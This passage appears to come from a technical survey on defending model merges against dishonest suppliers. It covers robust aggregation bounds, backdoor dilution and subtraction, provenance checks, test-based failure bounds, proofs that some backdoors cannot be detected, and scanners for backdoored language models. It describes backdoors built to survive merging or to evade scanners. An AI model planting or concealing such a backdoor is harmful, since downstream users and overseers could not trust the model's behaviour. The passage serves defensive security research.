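Roy and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their discussion of limitations, where they call the penalty "not a hard barrier" and disclaim any global safety guarantee. They also suggest that practitioners reject or redo any merge that drifts too far within the alignment subspace or scores below the budget. This stricter rule would exclude merges that the soft penalty only discourages, but a merge that passed could still comply with harmful requests that neither the subspace nor the score reflects.

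## What remains of the guarantees when a source is unverified?

SafeMERGE and AlignMerge deal with damage that honest suppliers cause by accident. A stranger who publishes a model may have chosen its weights to cause harm after a merge, and the person who downloads it can examine only the file and the model's behaviour on the prompts they try. They can rely on a guarantee only if they can check its premises or if it holds for every possible weight vector.

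### Premises that a dishonest supplier can break

| Guarantee | Premise at risk | What the recipient can check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear connectivity | Ordinary training produced the weights | The loss between the models, on the recipient's own data |
| Smoothness and curvature bounds | The source is near its optimum, and the curvature limit holds along the whole line | The gradient at the source, on the recipient's own data |
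| Fisher merging | The Fisher values are true | The values, by computing them again |
| Stability and PAC-Bayes bounds | The training data are honest, and so are the reported losses and settings | Almost nothing |
| Bounds for most random directions | The merge moves the weights at random | Nothing, because the supplier chooses the direction |
| Screens based on distance or variance | Harmful changes look unusual | The score, but not whether harm would affect it |
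| Safety tests | The prompts include whatever triggers the harm | Behaviour on the prompts tried |
| Region certified by the recipient | None about the source | Whether the merged weights lie in the region |

In Fisher merging, one false Fisher value can greatly change the merged weight. In the earlier example, source weights of 1 and 3 with Fisher information 9 and 1 gave a merged weight of 1.2. If the second supplier reports 81 instead of 1, the merged weight becomes 2.8. A recipient can avoid this by estimating the Fisher values on trusted examples.

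Checking that a source is at its optimum is of limited help because the check covers only losses the recipient has data to measure. If the gradient on mathematics problems is small, the recipient can conclude that merging will raise the mathematics loss only a little. That conclusion doesn't extend to the loss on inputs containing a backdoor trigger, which is a different function that the recipient has no data to measure.

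Two earlier results make no assumptions about the sources' training, but they protect the recipient very little. Dalili and Mahdavi's third theorem bounds the merged model's error in terms of its KL divergence from the sources. If a source contains a backdoor, a merged model with zero divergence from that source contains it too. The randomized-smoothing bound holds for any new weights, but only within a distance smaller than ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights.

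Li, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) showed in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* that language models which each pass safety tests can still produce a harmful model when merged. The recipient therefore has to test the merged model as well as each source, and even then a test can miss a trigger that the tester doesn't know.

The certified-region guarantee still holds when a source is unverified, because its proof covers every weight vector in the region, regardless of who chose the weights. The recipient has to compute the region around a model they trust, using their own data, and then either reject any merge that falls outside it or project that merge back into the region. A certificate from the supplier is useful only if the recipient can verify it.

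The region guarantees only the specified property. As the earlier example with a rare condition t showed, a certificate does not limit weights that the data never use, and a dishonest supplier can exploit that. A broader specification can limit those weights too. In the hand-worked model with weights (3, 1), each weight could move by up to 5/3. If we add a third input t with a weight of 0 and require the output to stay positive for every t between 0 and 1, the lowest possible output is 5 − 4r when each weight can move by up to r. The region shrinks to r < 5/4, and no trigger that uses t between 0 and 1 can succeed. This kind of specification is easy to write for one number, but nobody has a comparable one for all the prompts a language model might receive.

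### How far can one source move an average?

Without a certified region, a recipient can still choose a merging rule that limits the influence of each source. Most of the theory behind such rules comes from distributed training, in which many machines send updates to a central server. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of Byzantine inputs that can push the result arbitrarily far.

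An average has a breakdown point of zero, meaning that a single bad value can shift it by any amount. If nine sources give a weight the value 0.2 and the tenth gives it 1,000, the average is 100.18. Malkani (2026) makes the same point in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* about hospitals that train a shared model by averaging. Task arithmetic and Fisher merging have the same weakness because they are weighted sums. So does TIES, because one huge entry determines the elected sign and is then included in the mean.

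A weight of 100 would probably wreck the model, and the simplest test would reveal the damage. A modest change in a harmful direction is more worrying, so a useful rule has to keep the permitted change small, not just finite.

Norm clipping does this by shortening every task vector that is longer than some limit C:

θₘ = θ₀ + (1/n) · Σ τᵢ · min(1, C/‖τᵢ‖)

When each of n sources' changes is clipped to length C and the results are averaged, no source can contribute a change longer than C/n. With ten sources, one source can move the average by at most a tenth of the clip length compared with contributing nothing, or by a fifth compared with contributing the most different honest vector. The proof does not assume that most sources are honest or that the sources are similar. If three of the ten are dishonest, together they contribute at most 3C/10.

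Choosing the clip length C is difficult. In the earlier measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, an Alpaca task vector had length 3.14 and a harmful one only 0.071. Setting C = 3.14 leaves the Alpaca vector intact but allows one source in ten to move the merge by 0.314, more than four times the length of the harmful vector. Limiting that movement to 0.071 requires C = 0.71, which shortens the Alpaca vector by over three quarters. In tests on merged language models, *RogueMerge* (2026) found that clipping reduced usefulness too much and that screening sources by distance failed because honest task vectors differ so much.

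### Medians and their error bounds

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the sources' values at each weight. In the example with nine values of 0.2 and one of 1,000, it gives 0.2. If fewer than half the sources are dishonest, every merged weight is between the lowest and highest honest values for that weight. So if all the honest sources are in a certified box, the merged model is too, even when the dishonest sources are outside it.

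The geometric median of a set of weight vectors is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The average minimises the total squared distance, so distant points have a stronger pull on it. With unsquared distances, every source has the same pull, however far away it is. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) gives a short proof that this limits the damage dishonest sources can do. Let m be the mean of the honest sources, D the distance from m to the geometric median, and f the number of dishonest sources among n.

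1. By the triangle inequality, each honest source is at least D minus its own distance from m away from the geometric median.
2. Each dishonest source is at least its own distance from m, minus D, away from the geometric median.
3. The geometric median's total distance to all the sources cannot exceed m's total distance, since the geometric median has the smallest total of any point.
4. Combining these inequalities cancels the dishonest sources' distances from m and leaves

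D ≤ 2 · ( 1 + f/(n − 2f) ) · (average distance of the honest sources from m)

The multiplier is 2.25 when one source in ten is dishonest, 4 when one in three is, and 6 when four in ten are. At five in ten, the denominator is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, so the theorem does not cover a merge of two models when one comes from a dishonest source.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare several rules by a common standard. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if the squared distance from its result to the honest mean is at most κ times the variance of the honest inputs. Leaving out fixed numerical factors, their formulas give these values for ten sources:

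| Rule | One dishonest | Three dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 1.27 | 3.06 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.27 | 3.06 |
| Krum (picks the one source closest to its neighbours) | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the f highest and f lowest values at each weight) | 0.14 | 1.31 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.13 | 0.75 |

These are proved bounds on the position of the merged weights. Bounding the merged model's loss or its answers also requires one of the earlier smoothness or region arguments. The position bounds scale with the spread of the honest sources, so they are tight only when the honest sources' weights are close together.

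Some methods can't be used to merge only a few sources. Malkani points out that Krum needs at least 2f + 3 sources to handle f dishonest ones, so it needs five to handle one. With four sources and one dishonest, the trimmed mean is the same as the median. If two of the four are dishonest, none of the robust rules he studied has a guarantee.

Weighting the sources can also undo the protection. In a weighted median, a source with more than half the total weight determines the result alone. One dermatology centre in Malkani's experiments held 53.4% of the training images. When this centre was dishonest and the server weighted sources by how much data they held, the attack lowered the accuracy of the weighted medians and a related clipping rule by 16 to 25 percentage points. It lowered the accuracy of robust rules that counted each centre once by two to four points, in addition to the seven to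 ten points lost because the centre's honest data were missing. Combining a median with Fisher weights creates the same problem, because a supplier who overstates its Fisher values can obtain a majority of the total weight for any parameter.

### Do honest task vectors resemble one another?

In distributed training, the machines often work on the same task with similar data. Merging is most attractive when the sources have different skills, so the task vectors from honest sources may have little in common.

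Suppose there is no attacker, and three specialist models each differ from the base model in a different weight, with task vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), which keeps a third of each change. Their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so merging by median returns the base model and loses all three skills.

The geometric median does better here, but its guarantee doesn't reflect that. Suppose nine honest specialists have task vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Their mean has length 0.33, and each vector is 0.94 away from it. With a tenth, dishonest source, the bound allows the result to be 2.25 · 0.94 = 2.12 away from the honest mean, more than six times the mean's length. If the tenth source has a very long task vector at a right angle to all the others, the result is actually only about 0.1 away. Clipping at C = 1 keeps the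 distance to at most 0.13 for any tenth source, so its guarantee is much stronger for dissimilar specialists whose task vectors have similar lengths.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the cost of the similarity assumption with no dishonest participants at all. Twenty machines jointly trained a digit classifier on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. These are the test accuracies when the machines had similar data and when they had different data:

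| Rule | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The medians learned the most common digits and largely ignored the rest. Centred clipping limits each input's distance from a reference point. When that point is the base model, this is the same as clipping task vectors. In a further test, five of 25 machines were dishonest and targeted median rules. Plain averaging reached 92.7% accuracy, clipping 91.5% and the coordinate-wise median 64.3%, so a robust rule can do worse than plain averaging under some attacks.

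Better algorithms can't fully solve this problem, because an honest specialist can look exactly like a dishonest outlier. Suppose three sources give a weight the values 0, 0 and 1, and one of them may be dishonest. If the source that gave 1 is dishonest, the honest values have no variance, so a rule with any finite κ has to return 0. If a source that gave 0 is dishonest instead, the honest values are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The inputs are the same, so the rule still returns 0. Its squared error is then 0.25, which equals the variance, so κ must be at least 1. This is the lower limit f/(n − 2f) for f dishonest sources out of n, with f = 1 and n = 3.

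A second paper from largely the same group, by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), *Robust Distributed Learning*, shows that differences between honest sources also lower the breakdown point. Write L for the average honest loss and Lᵢ for the loss of honest source i. The paper assumes that at every weight vector

average of ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L‖²

Here G measures how much the sources disagree even where their average gradient is zero, and B how much the disagreement grows away from that point. For smooth, strongly convex losses, no algorithm can guarantee a limited error unless

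f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

When B = 0, the limit is the familiar one half. It falls to one third for B = 1, one sixth for B = 2 and one eleventh for B = 3, where one dishonest source in ten is too many. Below the limit, the unavoidable error grows in proportion to G². The impossibility result also applies to merging, because a merge is a distributed algorithm with a single round of communication. The paper's matching positive result relies on many rounds of training, so it does not apply to merging. The theorem describes the worst set of losses, so a particular merge may turn out better.

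In Malkani's experiments, robust rules that ignored data size gave the least influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In a heart-disease dataset this was the smallest hospital, with 6% of the training data, but in two cancer datasets it tended to be the larger institutions. In a merge of language models, the equivalent would be a specialist model whose skill no other model contributes.

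Several methods try to make the inputs more alike before applying a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues put the sources into random groups and average each group. Groups of two halve the variance but can double the dishonest share, because one bad source contaminates its whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* replaces each source with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, which brings the medians' κ down to the order of f/n, but the bound still grows with the variance of the original honest inputs. A recipient could also sort the sources by task and take a median within each group, but the analysis in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) has to allow for all the dishonest participants targeting the smallest group. Many merges have only one model per task, so each group would have a single member and no majority.

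The assumption is more reasonable when all the sources learned the same task. *Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging* (2025) merges models that different hospitals trained to detect heart defects in fetal ultrasound videos. It computes the geometric median of the models and weights each one by e^(−λd), where d is its distance from that median. With λ = 1, the weight before normalisation is 0.61 for a model at distance 0.5 and 0.14 for one at distance 2. A model from a dishonest source would keep its full influence if it stayed close to the others.

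### Diluting a backdoor

Researchers have proved results about where the weights end up after clipping or taking medians. They have tested defences built specifically against backdoors in merges, but have not proved that these defences remove a backdoor.

The simplest defense is averaging itself. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Here's a Free Lunch* that a backdoor in one source has less influence when several models are merged. They fine-tuned five BERT text classifiers, each with a different backdoor, and averaged them with one clean model. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the average attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer) fell from 95.0% to 23.1%. A clean model gave that answer to 18.4% of the same inputs by mistake, so little of the backdoors' effect remained. Fisher merging and TIES gave almost the same result as plain averaging.

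Dilution was less reliable with fewer or less suitable partners. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model with a single clean one, between 35% and 66% of the attacks still succeeded. With one clean partner trained on film reviews from another dataset, success rates ranged from 64% to over 99%. The rate was 67.3% in a test where the backdoored model had trained for nine passes over the data and its clean partner for three. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their work is empirical and gives no theory of how many models are enough.

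In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) averaged one backdoored CLIP model with nine clean ones, all fine-tuned on the same 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. After the merge, a classic backdoor succeeded on 0.3% of triggered images, but one designed to survive merging succeeded on 84.0%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 85.9% in both cases. Evidence that merging removes ordinary backdoors is therefore not evidence that it protects against a supplier who expects the merge. Pawlak and colleagues also found that some triggers exploit weaknesses of the base model. These triggers work even when every source is clean, so no rule for limiting bad sources can prevent them.

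### Subtracting a backdoor

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence based on task arithmetic. The defender trains a clean model and a second model with a simple, known trigger, such as a white square. The difference between their weights is a backdoor vector, which the defender subtracts during the merge. If different backdoors change the weights in similar ways, subtracting this vector should also weaken an unknown backdoor.

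In the merge with nine clean models, the defence reduced attack success from 84.0% to 65.3% and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, attack success fell from 27.3% to 16.6%. Against the strongest backdoor that Pawlak and colleagues tested, attack success on ImageNet photographs stayed above 99.8%. The defence depends on the unknown backdoor resembling the known one, although they describe it as free of assumptions because the defender needs no knowledge of the attack.

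Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, retested the method in June on merges of six image tasks and compared it with their own defence, LFPM (Linear Feature Path Minimization). LFPM trains an additional model to resist changes that mimic the effect of a backdoor, and then averages it into the finished merge. The table gives results for fully fine-tuned sources and for sources with low-rank adapters:

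| Defence | Attack success, full | Clean accuracy, full | Attack success, adapters | Clean accuracy, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% | 86.1% | 58.4% |
| Subtraction | 64.2% | 42.9% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% | 3.8% | 54.5% |

Subtraction lowered accuracy by about 20 points in both settings, far more than in the original single-task tests. LFPM did much better, and it also held attack success to 2.4% when the backdoor was designed with LFPM in mind. LFPM needs 10,000 clean images and further training, so the merge is no longer data-free.

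LFPM's theorem bounds the gap between the averaged model's output and the average of the two models' outputs. This bound has the same form as the earlier smoothness bound, with an unknown curvature constant, and it doesn't limit how often an attack succeeds. The low attack success rates come from measurements on the triggers tested.

### DiffSafeMerge

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, published a defence for image diffusion models in August. These models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and a backdoored one produces the attacker's picture when a trigger is present. DiffSafeMerge assumes a trusted base model and a handful of clean images, but not that the defender knows which source is bad. It works as follows:

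1. Divide each source's task vector into blocks that correspond to parts of the network.
2. Compare the merged network with and without each block, on noisy clean images and on the same images with artificial disturbances such as patches and textures. Repeat this at several merging ratios.
3. Give a block a high risk score if its effect grows under disturbance and keeps the same direction across ratios. Lower the score if removing the block harms normal image generation.
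4. Shrink risky blocks towards the base model, without giving their share to another source.
5. Try several strengths and keep the strongest one that raises the loss on clean images by at most 2%.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 pairs of sources in which one or both models had a backdoor. Plain averaging stopped the attack in ten pairs. The attack succeeded 48% to 100% of the time in three others and 0.2% of the time in the last pair. With DiffSafeMerge, it never succeeded in any pair. On the smaller images, there were no successes in 3,072 attempts per target, which puts the success rate below 0.125% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the tested trigger. Zhang and colleagues say they aim to mitigate backdoors, not to certify their complete removal.

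The method also proved fragile to changes in its settings on one of the pairs used to tune it. Any one of three changes raised attack success from zero to 100%: using 16 clean images instead of eight, using only two of the four kinds of disturbance, or redistributing the removed weight to the other source.

It is also unclear how much the risk scores contribute. On the same pair, shrinking all the blocks equally stopped the attack too, with better image quality than the full method (an FID of 51.7 against 57.1; lower is better). The base model alone scored 52.4, so this test doesn't show that DiffSafeMerge preserved anything useful from the sources.

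## How can a finished merge be checked?

The recipient of a merged model can repeat the arithmetic to establish whether the file is the declared merge, and test the model to measure its behaviour on ordinary inputs to within a known margin. Hidden behaviour is much harder to check. Scanners find many backdoors of familiar kinds, but cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors.

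### Recomputing the merge

A merge is a fixed calculation, so anyone who has the source files and the full recipe can repeat it. The recipe has to include the method, the scaling factors, the number format and, for methods such as DARE that drop entries at random, the random seed. Averaging takes about one addition per weight for each source. The recipient can then compare the hash of the repeated merge with the hash of the file they received. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

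If the hashes match, the file is the declared merge. If they differ, the cause may be harmless rounding. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place, so two programs that add the sources in different orders can produce different files.

Accepting small differences is risky, though. Many language models store their weights in the bfloat16 format, in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a check allows each of 7 billion weights to be off by one such step, the file can lie a distance of about 10 from the correct merge. The fine-tuning run on harmful requests described earlier moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights by only 0.071. A recipient who can recompute the merge should use the recomputed copy instead of the supplied file.

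### Signatures and provenance records

Comparing hashes only helps if the recipient knows the right hash for each source. A publisher can provide these by listing the hashes of all the model's files and digitally signing the list with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a specification for signing AI models this way. Provenance formats from ordinary software, such as SLSA, also record which inputs and steps produced a file.

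The record for a merge should contain the recipe and the hash of every source. The merging tool mergekit saves the recipe with the merged weights, but a recipe that identifies sources only by name is not enough, because a publisher can replace the files without changing the name.

Provenance shows where weights came from, not whether they are safe. In *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, the vendor Vulcora published seven small language models, each with a SHA-256 checksum. One contains a live trigger that Vulcora has not disclosed. A downloaded copy of that model can match its checksum and still contain the backdoor, because the checksum confirms only that the file is the one Vulcora released.

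Signatures are more useful against tampering by third parties. They also help after someone discovers a bad source, because good records show which merges contain it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in model files, which can run as soon as a user loads the model, from behaviour hidden in the weights. Malware scanners can detect the code but not the hidden behaviour.

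### Proofs about private sources

If the suppliers keep their weights secret, nobody else can repeat the merge, but a verifier can use cryptographic commitments in place of the files. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it, and some schemes let anyone add committed numbers without revealing them. Suppose the suppliers commit to source weights of 1 and 3, and the published average is 2. Combining the two commitments gives a commitment to 4, and a verifier can check that this is twice the published weight. Rounding, and the sorting and comparing steps in TIES, need more general proofs, which take more computation to produce.

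If a merge is published and its recipe is known, no proof can stop someone who has all the sources but one from recovering the last one, apart from rounding. For example, if the first of two sources is 1 and their average is 2, the second must be 2 · 2 − 1 = 3.

Proving that someone *trained* a source correctly is harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses such proofs as a defence against dishonest suppliers, and notes that they require considerably more work from the supplier than training alone. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a supplier who controls only those can still plant a backdoor in some models. The user could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together. This defence assumes that the user already knows which training procedure to ask for,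 so it doesn't help someone who relies on the supplier's expertise.

### What a passed test proves

The earlier calculation for 300 clean prompts works for any number. If a merged model passes n prompts drawn independently from those that users send, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% gives the 95% confidence limit on its failure rate p:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 3,000 prompts produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. One failure raises the limit to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%. Even a limit of 0.1% may be too high for a large service, since it allows 1,000 failures in a million requests.

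The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If a tester writes 30 requests and rewords each one 100 times, the model may respond the same way to every version of a request. In the worst case, the test then contains only 30 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. The limit also rises if the grader misses failures. If the grader misses a fifth of them, finding no failures on 3,000 independent prompts limits the failure rate to 0.125%.

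The limit also applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a test with 3,000 prompts has a 0.3% chance of including it, and a tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance. An attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary users never type. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that buys a loan classifier. The bank can easily confirm the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications, but the supplier could sell applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

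Every merge needs its own test, because a test result applies only to the weights that were tested. Source models that each pass can merge into a model that fails, as earlier examples showed. Changing λ from 0.5 to 0.6 also produces a new model, and a good result at 0.5 is weak evidence about 0.6 because safety can drop abruptly at the edge of a safety basin.

Testing many merges and keeping the best one weakens the bound on its failure rate. Suppose a developer makes 20 merges whose true failure rates are all just above 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 prompts without a failure. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so finding a merge with no failures is no longer good evidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%.

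The developer can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 merges, which raises the limit to 0.20%. With 1,000 merges, the limit would be 0.33%. This correction holds even if the results are correlated, but the developer has to fix the list of merges before testing. It therefore does not cover a search that uses past scores to design the next merge, such as the Bayesian search with about 60 trial merges described earlier. The simplest remedy is to choose a winner first and then test it once on 3,000 new prompts, which restores the 0.1% limit.

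### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

More testing cannot solve the problem of hidden behaviour in general. Goldwasser and colleagues study classifiers with a secret key. Whoever has the key can take any input, change it slightly and get a different answer. They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. They prove that undetectable backdoors exist in two settings:

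| What the inspector can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| The weights and the training data as well | Two kinds of model built on random features, including ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard to solve |

If an inspector can only query the model, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The statistical bound for ordinary prompts still holds, but testing 3 billion prompts instead of 3,000 would not reveal the backdoor.

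Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors is impossible is broader than what they prove, and a scanner may still find the backdoors that attackers actually use. The result for inspectors with full access doesn't cover transformers, and the theorems concern a model as its supplier delivers it, not an average of that model with others.

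The theorems also limit conservative checks, which reject any model they cannot prove safe. In the settings the theorems cover, an efficient check that never passes a backdoored model must also reject practically every clean one. If it passed 30% of clean models, for example, running it would help to tell clean models from backdoored ones, which the theorems rule out.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

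A user may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their approach builds on an older technique for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 7 + 5 can avoid asking for it directly:

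1. Pick a random number, say 20.
2. Ask the program for 7 + 20 and for 5 − 20. Modulo 100, the correct answers are 27 and 85.
3. Ask for 27 + 85. The correct answer is 12, the same as 7 + 5.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or 61%. After 101 repetitions, the chance that most results are wrong is about 1%, even if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong when asked directly. The same idea works against some backdoors. The user replaces the suspicious input with random ones that look like ordinary data, so an attacker would have to corrupt a large share of ordinary answers to succeed, which a simple accuracy test would reveal.

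Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into proofs that make no assumption about how the supplier built the model, provided it is accurate on average. The user doesn't even need to see the weights. But the proofs do make strong assumptions about the correct answers:

- If the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, the user can build an entire clean model. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.
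- If they are close to a linear or polynomial function, the user can compute a clean answer for one input at a time, which takes less work.

The clean answers are accurate on average and essentially independent of any backdoor, but some may be wrong. The 2024 paper also shows that no such method can work for every distribution of data. Nobody has shown that the right answers to a language model's prompts have the structure these methods need. A user can add 20 to a number and subtract it later, but there is no comparable operation for a request to write a program. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models.

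### How well do scanners work?

For language models, users therefore have to rely on scanners, which look for signs that known backdoors tend to leave. The largest organised test of these was TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, calls large language models an unsolved security challenge. Detectors in the October 2024 language-model round had an ROC-AUC below 0.6. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

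The hard part of detecting a backdoor seems to be finding its trigger. Reese and colleagues used known triggers to train simple classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal signals, when a backdoor was active. The best classifier for each backdoor had a ROC-AUC of 0.935 on average.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published stronger results in February. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

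1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collect 510 outputs under different settings. Some may reproduce training examples that include the trigger.
2. Extract strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string before ordinary prompts and measure its effects. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and the model pays little attention to it while processing the rest of the prompt.
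4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour by more than a set amount.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response, 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code, and none of 13 clean models. Most misses occurred because the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings or from the top ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-response models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output, and ICLScan must be given the hidden behaviour in advance.

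| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

These samples are small. With no false alarms on 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. With 5 misses in 41 models, the true miss rate could be as high as 24%. The 24% figure assumes the models were a random sample, but most were variants of a few models with the same trigger.

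If the measured rates are right, a clean scan is useful evidence about this kind of backdoor. A recipient who thought there was a 10% chance of such a backdoor could lower that estimate to 1.3% after a clean scan. False alarms matter more when someone scans a whole public repository. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models, about ten of every eleven alarms are false.

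Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be one part of a broader defence. The scanner also depends on memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this leakage step on their own backdoor, and only 1 of 512 samples leaked it.

Haselhorst and colleagues' alternative requires a clean reference model. They train the reference to imitate the suspect model's internal signals on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. Prompts related to the trigger tend to stand out, even if none contains the exact trigger. Someone still has to read the top prompts and decide whether the model is bad. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of prompts by relevance, the method scored 0.78 for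 one backdoor, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor with a fixed, meaningless trigger, it scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. They don't report how often the method would clear a bad model or flag a good one.

Users who can only query a model have weaker options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's outputs back in as inputs. The method caught 19% of cases at the single-prompt level, missed one of six model architectures entirely and produced two false positives.

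### Scanners that read only the weights

Some scanners don't run the model, which makes them fast enough to screen thousands of files. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each low-rank adapter to 20 statistics and trains a simple classifier on adapters known to be clean or poisoned. The classifier correctly labeled every unseen test adapter in three model families.

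Such scores can collapse once an attacker knows about the scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a test that identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker adapted to the test, it did so in 0 of 16. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that PEFTGuard, an adapter scanner, had almost perfect detection until a later attack made it ineffective. An error rate measured on existing backdoors therefore doesn't apply to a supplier who knows how the scanner works.

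### A public contest, and what it means for merges

In a 2026 contest, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors it had planted in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. Contestants had the full weights and could query the models. According to tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved a smaller warm-up model and three solved the first large model. Nobody fully solved the other two.

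False leads were common. tushard found that some harmless opening lines, including a greeting, made the first model write less secure password checks, but the planted trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, another contestant, zxsimon, tried a classifier meant to detect hidden behaviour from internal signals, but meaningless fake triggers scored about as high as real ones. Reese and colleagues report that models also develop exploitable weaknesses that nobody planted, so an alarm can be worth investigating even if the supplier is honest.

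Most of this evidence concerns fine-tuned models, and merging may change the signs that scanners look for. Merging often weakens a backdoor without removing it. In the TrojAI report, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05 on question-answering models whose backdoors worked only some of the time. This evidence is indirect, because those models acquired their weak backdoors in training rather than through a merge. A recipient therefore has reason to scan each source model before merging can weaken the signs of a backdoor, and then to scan the finished merge too.
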